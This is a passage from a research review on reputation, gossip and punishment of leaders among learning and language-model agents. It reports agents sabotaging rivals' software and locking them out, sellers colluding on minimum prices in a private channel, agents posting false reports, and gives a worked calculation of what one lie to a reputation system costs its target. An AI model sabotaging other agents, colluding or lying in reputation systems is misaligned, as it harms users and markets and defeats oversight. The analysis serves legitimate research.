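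In groups of ten with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, agents cooperated about 73% of the time in networks where a few agents had many connections. Cooperation fell to about 40% with 30 agents and 34% with 60, perhaps because gossip took longer to reach everyone. In groups of ten, cooperation fell to 47% when agents could misreport their scores to their own advantage.

When every agent could gossip with every other, an odd norm emerged in which an agent lowered its partner's score by about 1 after helping and raised it by about 1 after refusing to help. Agents helped partners with scores above −0.3 and refused those below −0.6. In Song and colleagues' example, two agents start at 0 and help each other, which gives each a payoff of 0.2 and lowers both scores to −1. They then refuse each other, and both scores return to 0.

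Under this norm, whether an agent refuses to help depends only on whether it helped the partner last time, so the norm doesn't distinguish justified refusal from defection. Agents with few connections in the uneven networks were more generous. They sometimes helped if both sides had helped at the last encounter, and always helped otherwise.

Song and colleagues describe the alternating policy as a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. They check the case of an agent that breaks the pattern once. It gets 0.5 at that step and loses 0.3 at the next, for the same total of 0.2 as if it had kept to the pattern. But under the rules as stated, an agent's partner keeps alternating whatever happens, so an agent that never helps gets 0.5 every other step, an average of 0.25 compared with 0.1 for following the norm. The real agents also hear gossip and observe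 their partners' actions, so they may be harder to exploit.

Other evidence suggests that COOPER agents do give helpers higher scores. Cooperation reached 56% when all scores started at −1 but only 38% when they all started at +1, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that helpers' scores tend to rise. The alternating norm may produce the same tendency without either agent judging the other's conduct. If A helps B and B refuses A, B's score falls because A has just helped it, and A's score rises because B has just refused it.

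Of these methods, this norm comes closest to marking leaders as bad. If B, C and D have all just helped A, each lowers A's score and refuses A next time. They are responding to their own last action, not to how much A has, so they would do the same if A were the poorest agent in the group. To an observer, though, they could seem to be punishing A for having received so much. An experimenter could confirm that A's wealth is not the cause by giving one agent a windfall and checking whether its scores fall.

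### The Reciprocity Gradient: working out what a rating is worth

Refusing A affects E's later income through other agents' ratings, and how those agents treat E may in turn affect their own ratings. Most learners have to discover these effects by trial and error.

In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, a learner calculates the effect instead. It observes the other agents and builds a model of how each one responds to reputations and rates others. It then simulates whole episodes with these models and works out how a small change in its own behaviour would alter every later reputation and payoff. If sᵢ is agent i's reputation, a change in it affects agent j's reputation by

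dsⱼ/dsᵢ = ∂sⱼ/∂sᵢ + Σₖ (∂sⱼ/∂sₖ)(dsₖ/dsᵢ).

The first term is the direct effect, which arises when j's treatment of i changes how i rates j. The sum adds the effects that pass through each agent k other than i and j.

The learner chooses how much to help, from 0 to 1, and how to rate an agent that has just had the chance to help it. It makes both choices only to increase its own total payoff. No new norm can emerge because the other agents never change. Against two agents that follow stern judging, the learner came to distinguish good recipients from bad ones, so it could use the difference between justified refusal and defection, but that difference came from the other agents.

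In one test, the population included an agent that helped more when its own reputation and its partner's were high, and another that never helped. The learner earned 99% of the payoff from full cooperation, partly by raising the helpful agent's reputation, which made that agent more generous. LR2 and a standard learning method ended up giving almost no help in the same test. When each pair of agents met only once, rating a partner highly could no longer bring the learner a direct return. Its payoff fell to 79%, and it began to give everyone the same rating.

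The learner thus praised others because it benefited from doing so. In a separate prisoner's dilemma test, it also exploited partners in good standing, refusing to help them while they helped it.

### Could learners come to mark leaders as bad?

None of these studies tests a norm that depends on who is ahead, so the conclusions about leaders below are inferences. Köster and colleagues' berry experiment offers some support, since a taboo on a harmless berry helped learners enforce a useful taboo. The agents did not invent the pointless rule; the game marked offenders by colour and rewarded others for hitting them. If a game marked the leader this way instead, learners would probably enforce that rule too.

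Learners could probably also adapt to a central assessor that followed stern judging but marked leaders as bad. Even agents without envy would gain by refusing leaders, so the difficult part would still be learning to help everyone else. Suppose each agent leads a fifth of the time by luck. A good label then brings a fifth less benefit, and helping is worthwhile only if 0.8γdb > c. If b is 5c, d has to be above 0.25 instead of 0.2. In Anastassacos and colleagues' groups of ten, it would take three fixed agents instead of two to start cooperation.

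Such a norm could survive even if agents sometimes took the lead by helping. Let p be the chance that an act of help puts the helper in the lead and so gives it a bad label. Refusing a good partner always gives a bad label, so when everyone else discriminates, helping is worthwhile if γ(1 − p)b > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, learners would keep helping as long as p was below about two thirds. The group would still lose b − c each time someone refused a leader.

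A high cooperation rate could hide this loss, as it can hide other kinds of unequal treatment. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, studied a population with a majority and a minority group. The norms in their model can rate an act differently depending on whether the donor and recipient belong to the same group, which gives 256 possible norms. One such norm applies stern judging within groups and simple standing between them. Agents can also consider group membership when deciding whom to help.

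Smit and Santos found that the choice of norm could lead a population to either fair or unfair cooperation. Q-learners reached fair cooperation under fewer norms than a stability analysis suggested, and when help brought little benefit, they reached it only if some agents were cooperative from the start. A biased norm can produce inequality even if agents ignore group membership when they act, because the bias is already in the reputations they rely on.

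A norm against leaders would have the same structure, with "the recipient is ahead" in place of "the recipient belongs to the other group". Most encounters would not involve a leader, so cooperation could remain high while leaders received little help. Smit and Santos also found that a defecting majority prompts the minority to defect, but not the reverse. Leaders are usually a minority, so the rest of the group might keep cooperating even if leaders stopped helping in response. The comparison is imperfect because agents can't change groups in this model, whereas any agent can take or lose the lead.

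For a norm against leaders to emerge without a central assessor, raters would need a reason to give leaders bad ratings. Only some of the methods in this section provide one.

Anastassacos and colleagues' raters gain nothing from their ratings, whatever they are. Imagined encounters with a copy of itself would discourage an agent from refusing leaders, provided that the copy has the same rank. An agent that refuses leaders would also refuse its copy whenever it was leading, and would miss out on b − c.

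Under LR2, raters have a reason to favour A, because they judge neighbours by what those neighbours give. A leader would get high ratings if it was generous and low ratings if it refused to help. A neighbour's wealth isn't part of the rater's reward.

COOPER's raters learn whatever scores are useful for deciding when to help. If agents could see payoffs, they might learn to refuse rich partners, but only if a partner's wealth predicted something about the agents' own future income. Wealth might predict this in a group where the rich had mostly got ahead by refusing to help others.

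The Reciprocity Gradient is the method most likely to find a profitable attack on a leader, because its learner calculates the payoff from each rating. Under stern judging, the learner might rate a helpful agent as bad even without envy. Suppose that in a group of five, where each new rating replaces the last, A helps E and E rates A as bad. On average, A will be a recipient once before it gets another chance to earn a good rating, with a one-in-four chance that E is the donor. E can then refuse to help A and still keep its own good rating, which saves E 0.25 on average if c = 1. A loses 3 on average if b = 3.

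E would gain the same amount by marking down any other agent, so this incentive alone would not lead E to target leaders. It would if E also competed with A for partners. The experiments did not test either case. When the learner faced agents that followed stern judging, the experimenters forced its ratings to always be honest.

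## Whether language-model agents pull down a rival who is ahead

The learners in the last three sections started with no habits and learned all their behaviour from rewards. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of human writing, has already learned a good deal about envy before its first game, including many warnings against it. Developers usually also train it to be considerate. An agent built on such a model might pull down a leader without gaining anything by it, as some people do when they burn a lucky player's money, or leave the leader alone even when it would gain from attacking.

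### A points game against a named rival

Pungalia, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, had eight models divide points between themselves and a rival. The models were GPT-5-mini, Claude-3.7-Sonnet, Gemini-2.0-Flash, Llama-4-Maverick, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, Grok-3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Qwen 3.

Each conversation had three turns. The model first picked one of four options, each of which gave some points to the model and some to its rival. The researchers then told it that it was leading or lagging, marginally or significantly, and let it change its choice. On the last turn they told it which option the rival had picked, and it could change again.

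The rival was only a name in the prompt, and the researchers assumed its move. Each of the eight models faced the other seven, which makes 56 pairings. Four versions of the cue and four assumed moves give 16 cases per pairing, so there were 896 conversations for each of three payoff matrices. The table shows the points for the model and its rival, with the model's resulting position in brackets.

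| Option | "Constant gap" | "Increasing gap" | "Decreasing gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 7 (behind by 2) | 5, 7 (behind by 2) | 5, 9 (behind by 4) |
| Second | 4, 2 (ahead by 2) | 4, 1 (ahead by 3) | 4, 1 (ahead by 3) |
| Third | 1, −1 (ahead by 2) | 2, −2 (ahead by 4) | 1, −2 (ahead by 3) |
| Fourth | −3, −5 (ahead by 2) | −1, −6 (ahead by 5) | −3, −4 (ahead by 1) |

A model that maximized only its own points would always take the first option. In the increasing-gap matrix, moving from the first option to the second lowers the model's score by 1 point and the rival's by 6. If λ is again the value an agent puts on each unit its rival loses, the move is worthwhile when λ is above one sixth. Moving to the third option lowers the model's score by another 2 points and the rival's by another 3, which is worthwhile when λ is above two thirds. Moving to the fourth is worthwhile when λ is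 above three quarters. A model's choice therefore gives a rough range for its λ.

A preference for equality would not explain switching to the second option, because that option leaves the two players 3 points apart, while the first leaves them 2 apart. A model that switches prefers to be ahead, or at least not behind.

The cue on the second turn could make this a real test of penalties for success, because the rival has not yet done anything and the model is offered the same four options whether it leads or lags. If it takes more from a leading rival than from a trailing one, it is reacting to the lead. On the third turn, the model is told what the rival supposedly did, so retaliation becomes possible. Pungalia and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented Model X, which starts on the third option and moves to the fourth when told that it is marginally behind, giving up 3 points to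 take 4 from its rival.

### Two problems with the matrices and scores

Pungalia and colleagues print an increasing-gap matrix in which the lead grows from 3 to 5 as the model's own points fall from 4 to −1. This contradicts their claim that in this matrix "higher own points also widen the lead", so that a model has no conflict between earning more and staying ahead. The matrix is useful for measuring envy because it does create this conflict.

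The decreasing-gap matrix has the opposite problem. The paper describes it as a trade-off between points and lead, but from the second option to the fourth, a model loses both points and lead. The labels seem to describe how the gap changes down the list of options, but the paper interprets them as describing how it changes when a model earns more. The gap in the constant-gap matrix isn't quite constant either, since the first option leaves the model behind.

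There is a similar difficulty with the scores. The study rates each choice on three measures, which it calls self-first, gap-focus and peer-reduce. Self-first is meant to show how much a model prioritises its own points, but the printed formula is

(highest own points available − own points chosen) / (highest − lowest own points available).

The self-first score is 0 when the model takes as much as it can and 1 when it takes as little as it can. The results confirm that the researchers used the formula in this form, because they report a score of 0.125, which equals (5 − 4)/(5 + 3), for models that always took the second option in the constant-gap matrix. So where the study reports high self-interest, the model was giving up points.

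Gap-focus compares the lead a model chose with the largest lead available, and peer-reduce measures how far the model pushed down the rival's points. Both scores depend on the matrix as well as on the model. The next table gives the scores that the printed formulas produce for a model that always takes the second option.

| Measure | "Constant gap" | "Increasing gap" | "Decreasing gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
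| Self-first | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Gap-focus | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Peer-reduce | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Pungalia and colleagues report that concern with relative advantage falls in the increasing-gap matrix and recovers in the decreasing-gap matrix, where competitive behaviour peaks. A model that never changed its choice would produce both patterns. But the reported rise in self-first between the constant-gap and decreasing-gap matrices requires models to have switched to options that gave them fewer points.

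### What the models chose

The strongest evidence of envy comes from Llama-4-Maverick. In the January 2026 revision of the study, it has high self-first and peer-reduce scores in the constant-gap matrix. If the self-first score is read correctly, these results mean that the model gave up its own points and lowered its rival's. In the increasing-gap matrix, it moved from moderate options to ones that hurt the rival badly, even when it lost points itself. A model that moves from the second option to the fourth in that matrix loses 5 points, and its rival loses 7.

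Claude-3.7-Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 took the second option on every turn of both the constant-gap and increasing-gap games. If they were weighing their own points against the rival's losses, their λ was between one fifth and two thirds, which overlaps with the range for the students who gave up 1 to remove 3 from lucky classmates. But neither model responded to the cue. Both gave up a point as readily when they were already beating the rival as when the rival led. This is a preference for being in front, which differs from E's habit of singling out whoever leads.

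Claude explained its choice in ethical terms, noting that both sides gained points and that it kept "a modest advantage". Pungalia and colleagues report that Mistral-Small also reliably took the second option and justified it as fair. Yet they call Mistral consistently cooperative, with the lowest envy scores of all, while they say that Claude's and DeepSeek's ethical language may hide competitive positioning. Identical choices would have earned identical scores, so if Mistral's scores really were lower, it must often have taken the first option. That would fit the abstract, which describes Mistral as maximising its own gains.

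GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash changed their choices in response to the rival's moves, while Grok-3-mini mostly prioritized its own total. In one case, GPT-5-mini chose the second option and explained that the first would leave it "worse off comparatively". The appendix lists this as non-envious reasoning, although the study defines envy partly as a willingness to accept a loss to reduce someone else's advantage.

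Two of the clearest cases of a model hurting itself to hurt its rival look more like retaliation. After its rival made an aggressive move, Qwen switched from the first option to the third, which in the constant-gap matrix meant giving up 4 points to take 8 from the rival. DeepSeek matched a rival's choice of the fourth option and explained, in a message the appendix classes as envious, that it would not let the rival exploit cooperation. That message also shows that DeepSeek didn't always take the second option.

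Settling the question would require comparing how often each model moved to a more damaging option after being told it was behind with how often it did so after being told it was ahead. Pungalia and colleagues describe some models' reactions to this cue but do not give these rates in their text.

Even with those rates, the game would be little evidence of how agents behave in groups where they know each other, because no third party sees the choice and neither the rival nor a later partner can respond to it. A system prompt also presents the game as a 100-point evaluation, so a model may reasonably assume its task is to beat the rival. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

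### Asking the models about envy

In the same study, the models also answered questionnaires that psychologists use to measure envy in people, with another model's name in place of the envied person's. (Claude-Haiku replaced Claude-3.7-Sonnet here.) The models often agreed with hostile statements. When asked about GPT-5-mini being more intelligent, Gemini-2.0-Flash replied, "The audacity of a lesser model surpassing me is infuriating."

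This is hard to interpret because a language model can write in the voice of an envious character, and a statement such as "It is hard to bear when..." tends to prompt that voice. In a separate questionnaire about siblings, the same Gemini model was the most modest of the eight. Pungalia and colleagues acknowledge that models may report emotional states they don't have.

The researchers argue that one questionnaire, on envy at work, matches behaviour in the points game, because Llama-4-Maverick showed the strongest sensitivity to threats. They base this on a correlation of −0.68 between Llama's answers and the pattern found in people. But a negative correlation means that Llama's answers ran opposite to the human pattern, more so than any other model's. The questionnaire therefore doesn't support the result from the game, and the only evidence for that result is the game itself.

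### Punishment in groups of copies

In the points game, a model could only choose among fixed divisions. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let models decide whom to punish. Seven agents, all running on the same model, played a public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined one of two groups. Only members of the sanctioning group could reward and punish each other after contributing.

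Each agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into its group's pot, which the computer multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the members. In the sanctioning group, agents then got another 20 tokens to keep or spend on sanctions. Each token spent either gave another agent 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment. If all seven contributed everything, each finished the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

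The agents could see everyone's current contribution, so they could punish either the free riders, who were the richest before sanctions, or the largest contributors, as some students in Herrmann and colleagues' study did. But the computer reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so they couldn't track one another over time, and no agent could build a personal reputation.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the models into four patterns of behaviour. They based their design on a 2006 experiment with people, which is shown in the last row of the table.

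| Players | Pattern | Mean contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | increasingly cooperative | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | increasingly cooperative | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | increasingly cooperative | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | increasingly cooperative | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | increasingly defecting | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |
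| o3-mini (low effort) | no change | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | no change | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | unstable | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | unstable | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| People | not classified | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |

The models in the last three patterns are reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Most models had five runs, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort had only one each, which is weak evidence for their "unstable" label.

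Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people did the opposite. The models' preference saved their groups many tokens, because a punishment destroys 4 tokens and a reward only moves one from one agent to another. But the ratio of rewards to punishments doesn't show how much an agent punished overall. One agent running on o3-mini at medium effort contributed 10 tokens in each round and gave no punishments or rewards in the rounds whose sanctions the paper quotes.

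The published results don't break down punishments by how much the target had contributed, so they don't show whether any model punished high contributors. The closest evidence is the history of one o1-mini agent. In the first round it joined the sanctioning group and contributed 10 tokens, which it later said was about the same as the others. It ended the round at −10.71 and blamed the punishments it had received. If the average contribution was 10, it would have had 46 tokens before any sanctions, so it lost about 57, the equivalent of roughly 19 punishments. Any punisher that had contributed 10 or less would have been engaging in antisocial punishment, as Herrmann and colleagues define it.

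The agent then moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing. This is a single case, and the agent was a middling contributor, not a leader. But it shows how poorly aimed punishment can drive a willing contributor out of the group where contributing is worthwhile.

Agents in the most cooperative groups had little opportunity to penalise success. Once all the Llama agents contributed 20 tokens, they differed only in the rewards they had received. In the last round, one of them proposed giving priority to agents that had received fewer rewards. This would narrow the gap by helping those behind, as the students in Dawes and colleagues' study did with their positive tokens.

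Reputation seems to have played almost no part in these decisions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the agents' stated reasons, and concern for reputation appeared in under 3% of the explanations for punishing and rewarding. One would expect this, since labels changed every round.

### Do reasoning models punish less?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models, with one model in each pair using reasoning and the other not. In one punishment game, the model was told that it had given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back. In another, it was told that one player had taken points from a second. In both games, it could then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. Each model played each game 100 times.

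| Models (without reasoning → with reasoning) | Punished its own partner | Punished on another's behalf |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash → its Thinking version | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |

In the fourth pair, Claude-3.7-Sonnet with and without extended thinking, reasoning reduced punishment of the model's own partner but increased punishment on another's behalf, as it did with DeepSeek. Reasoning therefore lowered both kinds of punishment in two model families and had mixed effects in the other two. Its effect on cooperation was more consistent. In a one-shot public goods game, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials and o1 in 20.

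All of the targets had done something wrong, so these games can't show whether a model would punish an honest leader. The targets were also ahead of the punisher, so some of the punishment may have been levelling. The partner that kept its points finished with 200 to the model's 50, and the thief in the other game had 130 to the model's 100. In both games, punishing uses 6 of the model's points and narrows the gap by 24. A model that punished only because it was behind should do so about equally often in the two games, or more often where the gap is larger. GPT-4o and o1 both punished far more often where the gap was smaller, which suggests that they were responding to the offence. The Gemini and DeepSeek models punished at high rates in both games, so their results don't help to separate the two motives.

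Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 agents play ten rounds of a public goods game without punishment, in groups of four. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of o1. In mixed groups, however, the o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them. The GPT-4o agents could respond only by contributing less themselves, and they did. A penalty on the richest player would have fallen on the free-riders in these mixed groups, much as it did in Hughes and colleagues' orchard game.

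### Rivals with incompatible instructions

Agents can also attack each other because their tasks conflict. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an experiment in which three agents running on the same model were told to convert the same piece of software, each to a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at the start. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times per model and watched for four hours each time.

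With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed on some way to stop. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. Agents that reached a truce often did so after realising that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then undid its win and agreed to a truce.

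Each agent attacked whatever was overwriting its work and would have done so even if the rival had been failing at everything else, so this was not a penalty for success in the sense used here. But the situation resembles competition for partners, because only one version of the software could be in place at a time. The agent whose version was installed was in the lead, and the other two could finish their tasks only by displacing it. An observer who recorded only the targets would see agents repeatedly bringing down the current leader and might mistake this for envy.

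Rivalry alone did not produce such attacks. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. The sellers could all gain by cooperating, whereas the three programmers could not unless at least two of them gave up their instructions.

As in the other studies, the agents had no reputations to protect. Anthropic notes that agents currently lack the institutions that keep people honest with each other, including a reputation they could lose. Given the gap between Mythos 5 and the two older models, Llama-4-Maverick's apparent envy and Claude-3.7-Sonnet's indifference to the cue may also not carry over to their successors.

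## Gossip and ratings among language-model agents

The language models in the previous section had little or no reputation to protect. Once agents can learn about each other's past behaviour, E may lose help by refusing A. But E can also harm A in a new way, by falsely telling the others that A refused to help.

### Strategies passed down through generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), twelve agents played a donation game for twelve rounds. Each agent started with 10 units. A donor could give up any amount, the recipient received twice as much, and no two agents met more than once. The donor could see what share of its resources the recipient had given away on its last turn as donor, what the recipient's partner on that turn had given on its own previous turn, and so on up to three steps back. The donor could therefore tell whether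 a recipient had refused a stingy partner or a generous one.

After each game, the richest half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote their own versions and joined the next game. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs each for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. All agents in a run used the same model.

Only the Claude populations clearly grew richer over the generations, and they did so in only three of five runs. In the best run of each model, the average donation rose by 4.35% per generation with Claude and 1.23% with Gemini, and fell by 1.65% with GPT-4o. In Claude's three successful runs, the first generation gave away at least 50% on average, while in the other two it gave 44% and 47%. This looks like the tipping point that appeared among reinforcement learners, although five runs are too few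 to locate it.

Selection may not be the whole explanation. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so the model may drift towards generosity whenever it rewrites a strategy, a possibility Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) therefore includes a condition without selection in its experiment.

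In a second version, donors could also spend x units to take 2x from the recipient. Gemini agents did this in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%. Compared with the version without punishment, the Gemini populations ended up much poorer, the GPT-4o populations about the same, and the Claude populations richer. Five Claude runs contain about 7,200 encounters, so 0.06% is roughly four punishments. The threat of punishment may have helped the Claude agents, but results varied so much between runs that the improvement could also be luck.

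None of the six sample strategies in the paper takes the recipient's wealth into account, although donors could see it and had a reason to punish the rich. Only the top half of agents survived, and an agent just below the cut-off closed the gap with a rival by x for every x it spent on punishing that rival. The punishment rates don't show whether the Gemini agents were punishing misers, the rich or everyone.

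### Public gossip in ALIGN

Vallinder and Hughes suggested letting recipients write reviews of donors. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested such a system, called ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network). A donor can give up 1 unit to give the recipient 5. Only the two of them see what the donor does, and the recipient then publishes a message about it in a public log. Each pair of the nine agents meets once, for a total of 36 encounters, and each agent is a donor four times and a recipient four times.

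Zhu and colleagues first work out when purely self-interested agents could cooperate in such a game:

- If the agents know which round is the last, they will refuse in that round because nothing follows it. A good reputation is then worthless in the round before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the start.
- If the game has no known end but nobody else learns what a donor did, agents will also refuse, since no future partner can respond.
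- If the game has no known end and everyone sees every act, cooperation can last as long as γ ≥ c/b, where γ is again the discount on future reward.
- If agents learn about each other only through gossip, the condition is the same, provided that recipients report honestly.

The condition comes from comparing two streams of payoffs. An agent that keeps helping pays c as donor, receives b on its next turn, pays c again, and so on, which adds up to

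−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

An agent that refuses gets nothing from then on. Helping is therefore worthwhile if γb is at least c, or γ is at least 0.2 when b is 5 and c is 1. Universal refusal is also stable under the same rules, so the propositions show that gossip can support cooperation, but not that agents will reach it.

The strategy in the gossip proof shares a flaw with image scoring. Donors refuse anyone who has a bad report, and recipients report every refusal, so a donor that refuses a known defector gets a bad report itself and would do better to help. The proposition still holds if recipients report only refusals of agents in good standing, as under the standing rule.

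A more serious problem for A is that a recipient's payoff doesn't depend on what it writes. Zhu and colleagues conclude that recipients have no reason to lie, but recipients have no reason to tell the truth either. An agent with even the slightest envy would prefer to lie about a leader, whereas in the earlier calculations it took far more envy for an agent to refuse a leader in good standing.

Each ALIGN agent has two modules, both calls to a language model. The action module decides whether to help, based on the agent's own experience and the public log. The gossip module picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message. The prompts instruct the agent to maximise its own long-term payoff, not its rank.

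### When gossip produced cooperation

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models and ran each version five times. The table shows how often donors helped. In the last column, donors could also publish their own account, true or false, of what they had done.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip plus donors' own reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% | 0% | 73% |
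| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 71% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 94% |

The last four, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, behaved much as the propositions predict. They refused everyone when a good reputation was worthless and mostly helped when it was valuable. The reasoning models in the previous section may therefore have free ridden because they gained nothing from a good reputation. GPT-4o Mini helped almost everyone even when it knew which round was last, so its 99% is weaker evidence that gossip works.

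The two strongest reasoning models also responded to the discount factor. When the prompt set γ at 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, DeepSeek with reasoning never helped and o4-mini helped 1% of the time. At 0.5, they helped 80% and 97% of the time. Both models still cooperated fully when the prompt left out its standard explanation of how to look for an equilibrium, but the cooperation rates of LLaMA and Kimi fell to 58% and 46%.

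Written messages worked better than bare labels. When recipients could publish only a 0 or a 1, cooperation fell sharply unless Zhu and colleagues told the agents which one meant good. Anastassacos and colleagues' Q-learners also had difficulty agreeing on what a label meant. Agents can understand a message such as "he refused to help me" without first agreeing on its meaning, and they can also learn from it what the writer thinks they should do about the refusal.

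### What one false report takes from a leader

Suppose A helps E, but E reports that A refused. A will be a recipient m more times, and each donor it meets believes the report with probability p. A then loses pmb on average. With the usual b = 3, four turns left as a recipient, and donors that all believe the report, A loses 12.

If E had refused A, A would have lost 3. If E had punished A instead of helping, A would have lost 6 and E would have lost 1. In both cases A could truthfully have reported E. With the false report, A loses more and E loses nothing, because the other donors harm A by refusing to help. Those donors also gain, since each avoids the loss from helping and, if observers believe the report too, keeps its good reputation. Only A and E know what happened, so nobody else can check the report.

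A's loss depends on what donors do with reports. The table assumes that the others find out about the lie half the time and then refuse E once, so lying loses E 1.5 on average. The last column shows how much E must value A's losses, relative to its own gains, before it lies.

| How donors treat reports | Times A is refused | A's loss | E lies if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad report counts forever | 4 | 12 | 0.125 |
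| The same, but only half the donors believe it | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Each new report replaces the last | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Donors go by the majority of the last three reports | 0 | 0 | never |

The first row corresponds to the strategy in the ALIGN proof. In the third row, A regains its good reputation as soon as it helps somebody who reports honestly. A majority rule stops a lone liar completely if pairs meet only once and A has at least three reports, so E would need an accomplice. The drawback, as with finer reputation scores, is that E can occasionally refuse to help A and still receive help.

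Rating the raters is hard. If A disputes E's report, the other agents see two agents contradicting each other, each with one dispute on its record. If E lies only about A, its record looks no worse than A's. But if the lead passes from A to B to C and E lies about each of them, E has three disputes while each of them has one. A group that counts disputes will eventually catch E, but only after three leaders have lost help.

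A platform can also allow for a normal rate of mistaken complaints. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulate a marketplace whose operator sees complaints but never learns whether they are justified. If every complaint lowered a seller's rating, customers' mistakes would hurt honest sellers. The rating system therefore ignores complaints up to a rate of about 7.5% and penalises only the excess.

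The penalty also grows with the seller's rating, because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully. With their settings, a top-rated seller loses about 4.6 times as much per excess complaint as one with the lowest rating. This makes sense against trusted sellers that cheat, but a rival that could file enough false complaints to pass the 7.5% threshold would do the most damage by targeting the most trusted seller. The experiment doesn't test this, because only buyers file complaints in the simulation, sometimes by mistake.

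### ALIGN's tests with liars

Some ALIGN agents published false reports without being told to. In one case, a Qwen agent received help from a donor called Jack, then wrote, "Jack defected, and such actions must be discouraged," and advised the others to stop helping him. E would write the same kind of report, but the Qwen agent also stressed the importance of reliable feedback in that message, so it may well have misread what happened. A Gemini agent made the opposite mistake and praised a donor that had refused to help it. A false accusation does the same harm to the accused agent whether the writer was envious or confused.

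Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that always refused to help, praised each other and criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the attackers. According to Zhu and colleagues, capable agents compared the public reports with their own experience and disregarded the false ones.

Experience can help here only in a limited way. No pair meets twice, so an agent that A has helped can never help A back. But agents can use experience to judge the raters, because an agent that reads a false report about itself knows that the writer lies. The attackers made this easy by lying about everyone and helping no one. E helps everyone except the leader and lies only about the leader, so most of the group would never catch it in a lie. The result also compares average earnings, which could stay high even if one victim lost nearly all the help it received.

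All agents in ALIGN read the same log, but they can still disagree about which messages to believe. That disagreement could spread, as it can under private assessment.

The last column of the results table suggests that a right of reply, an obvious protection for A, can backfire. Letting donors describe their own actions lowered cooperation for six of the eight models and raised it only for Gemini. LLaMA agents helped 15% of the time and reported their actions truthfully 15% of the time, which suggests that they nearly always claimed to have helped. A denial carries little information when defectors can make one as easily as the falsely accused.

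### Ratings in simulated markets

Simulated marketplaces usually let only buyers rate sellers, so sellers cannot attack competitors in the most direct way, by giving them bad ratings. Zhu and colleagues built one with six sellers, who could save money by supplying poor goods, and six buyers, who could publish reviews. With the reasoning version of DeepSeek, the share of high-quality goods rose from 11% without reviews to 99% with them. With GPT-4o Mini, it rose only from 0% to 13%. Because sellers could not review one another, the gain came entirely from holding sellers to account for their own goods.

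Sellers can't lower a rival's rating in TruthMarketTwin either. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o for both the buyers and the sellers in this market. Sellers chose the real and the advertised quality of their goods, and buyers learned the real quality only after paying. Buyers then gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which became public some rounds later. In some versions sellers could message each other, but they couldn't message buyers, so they had no way to spread rumours to a competitor's customers.

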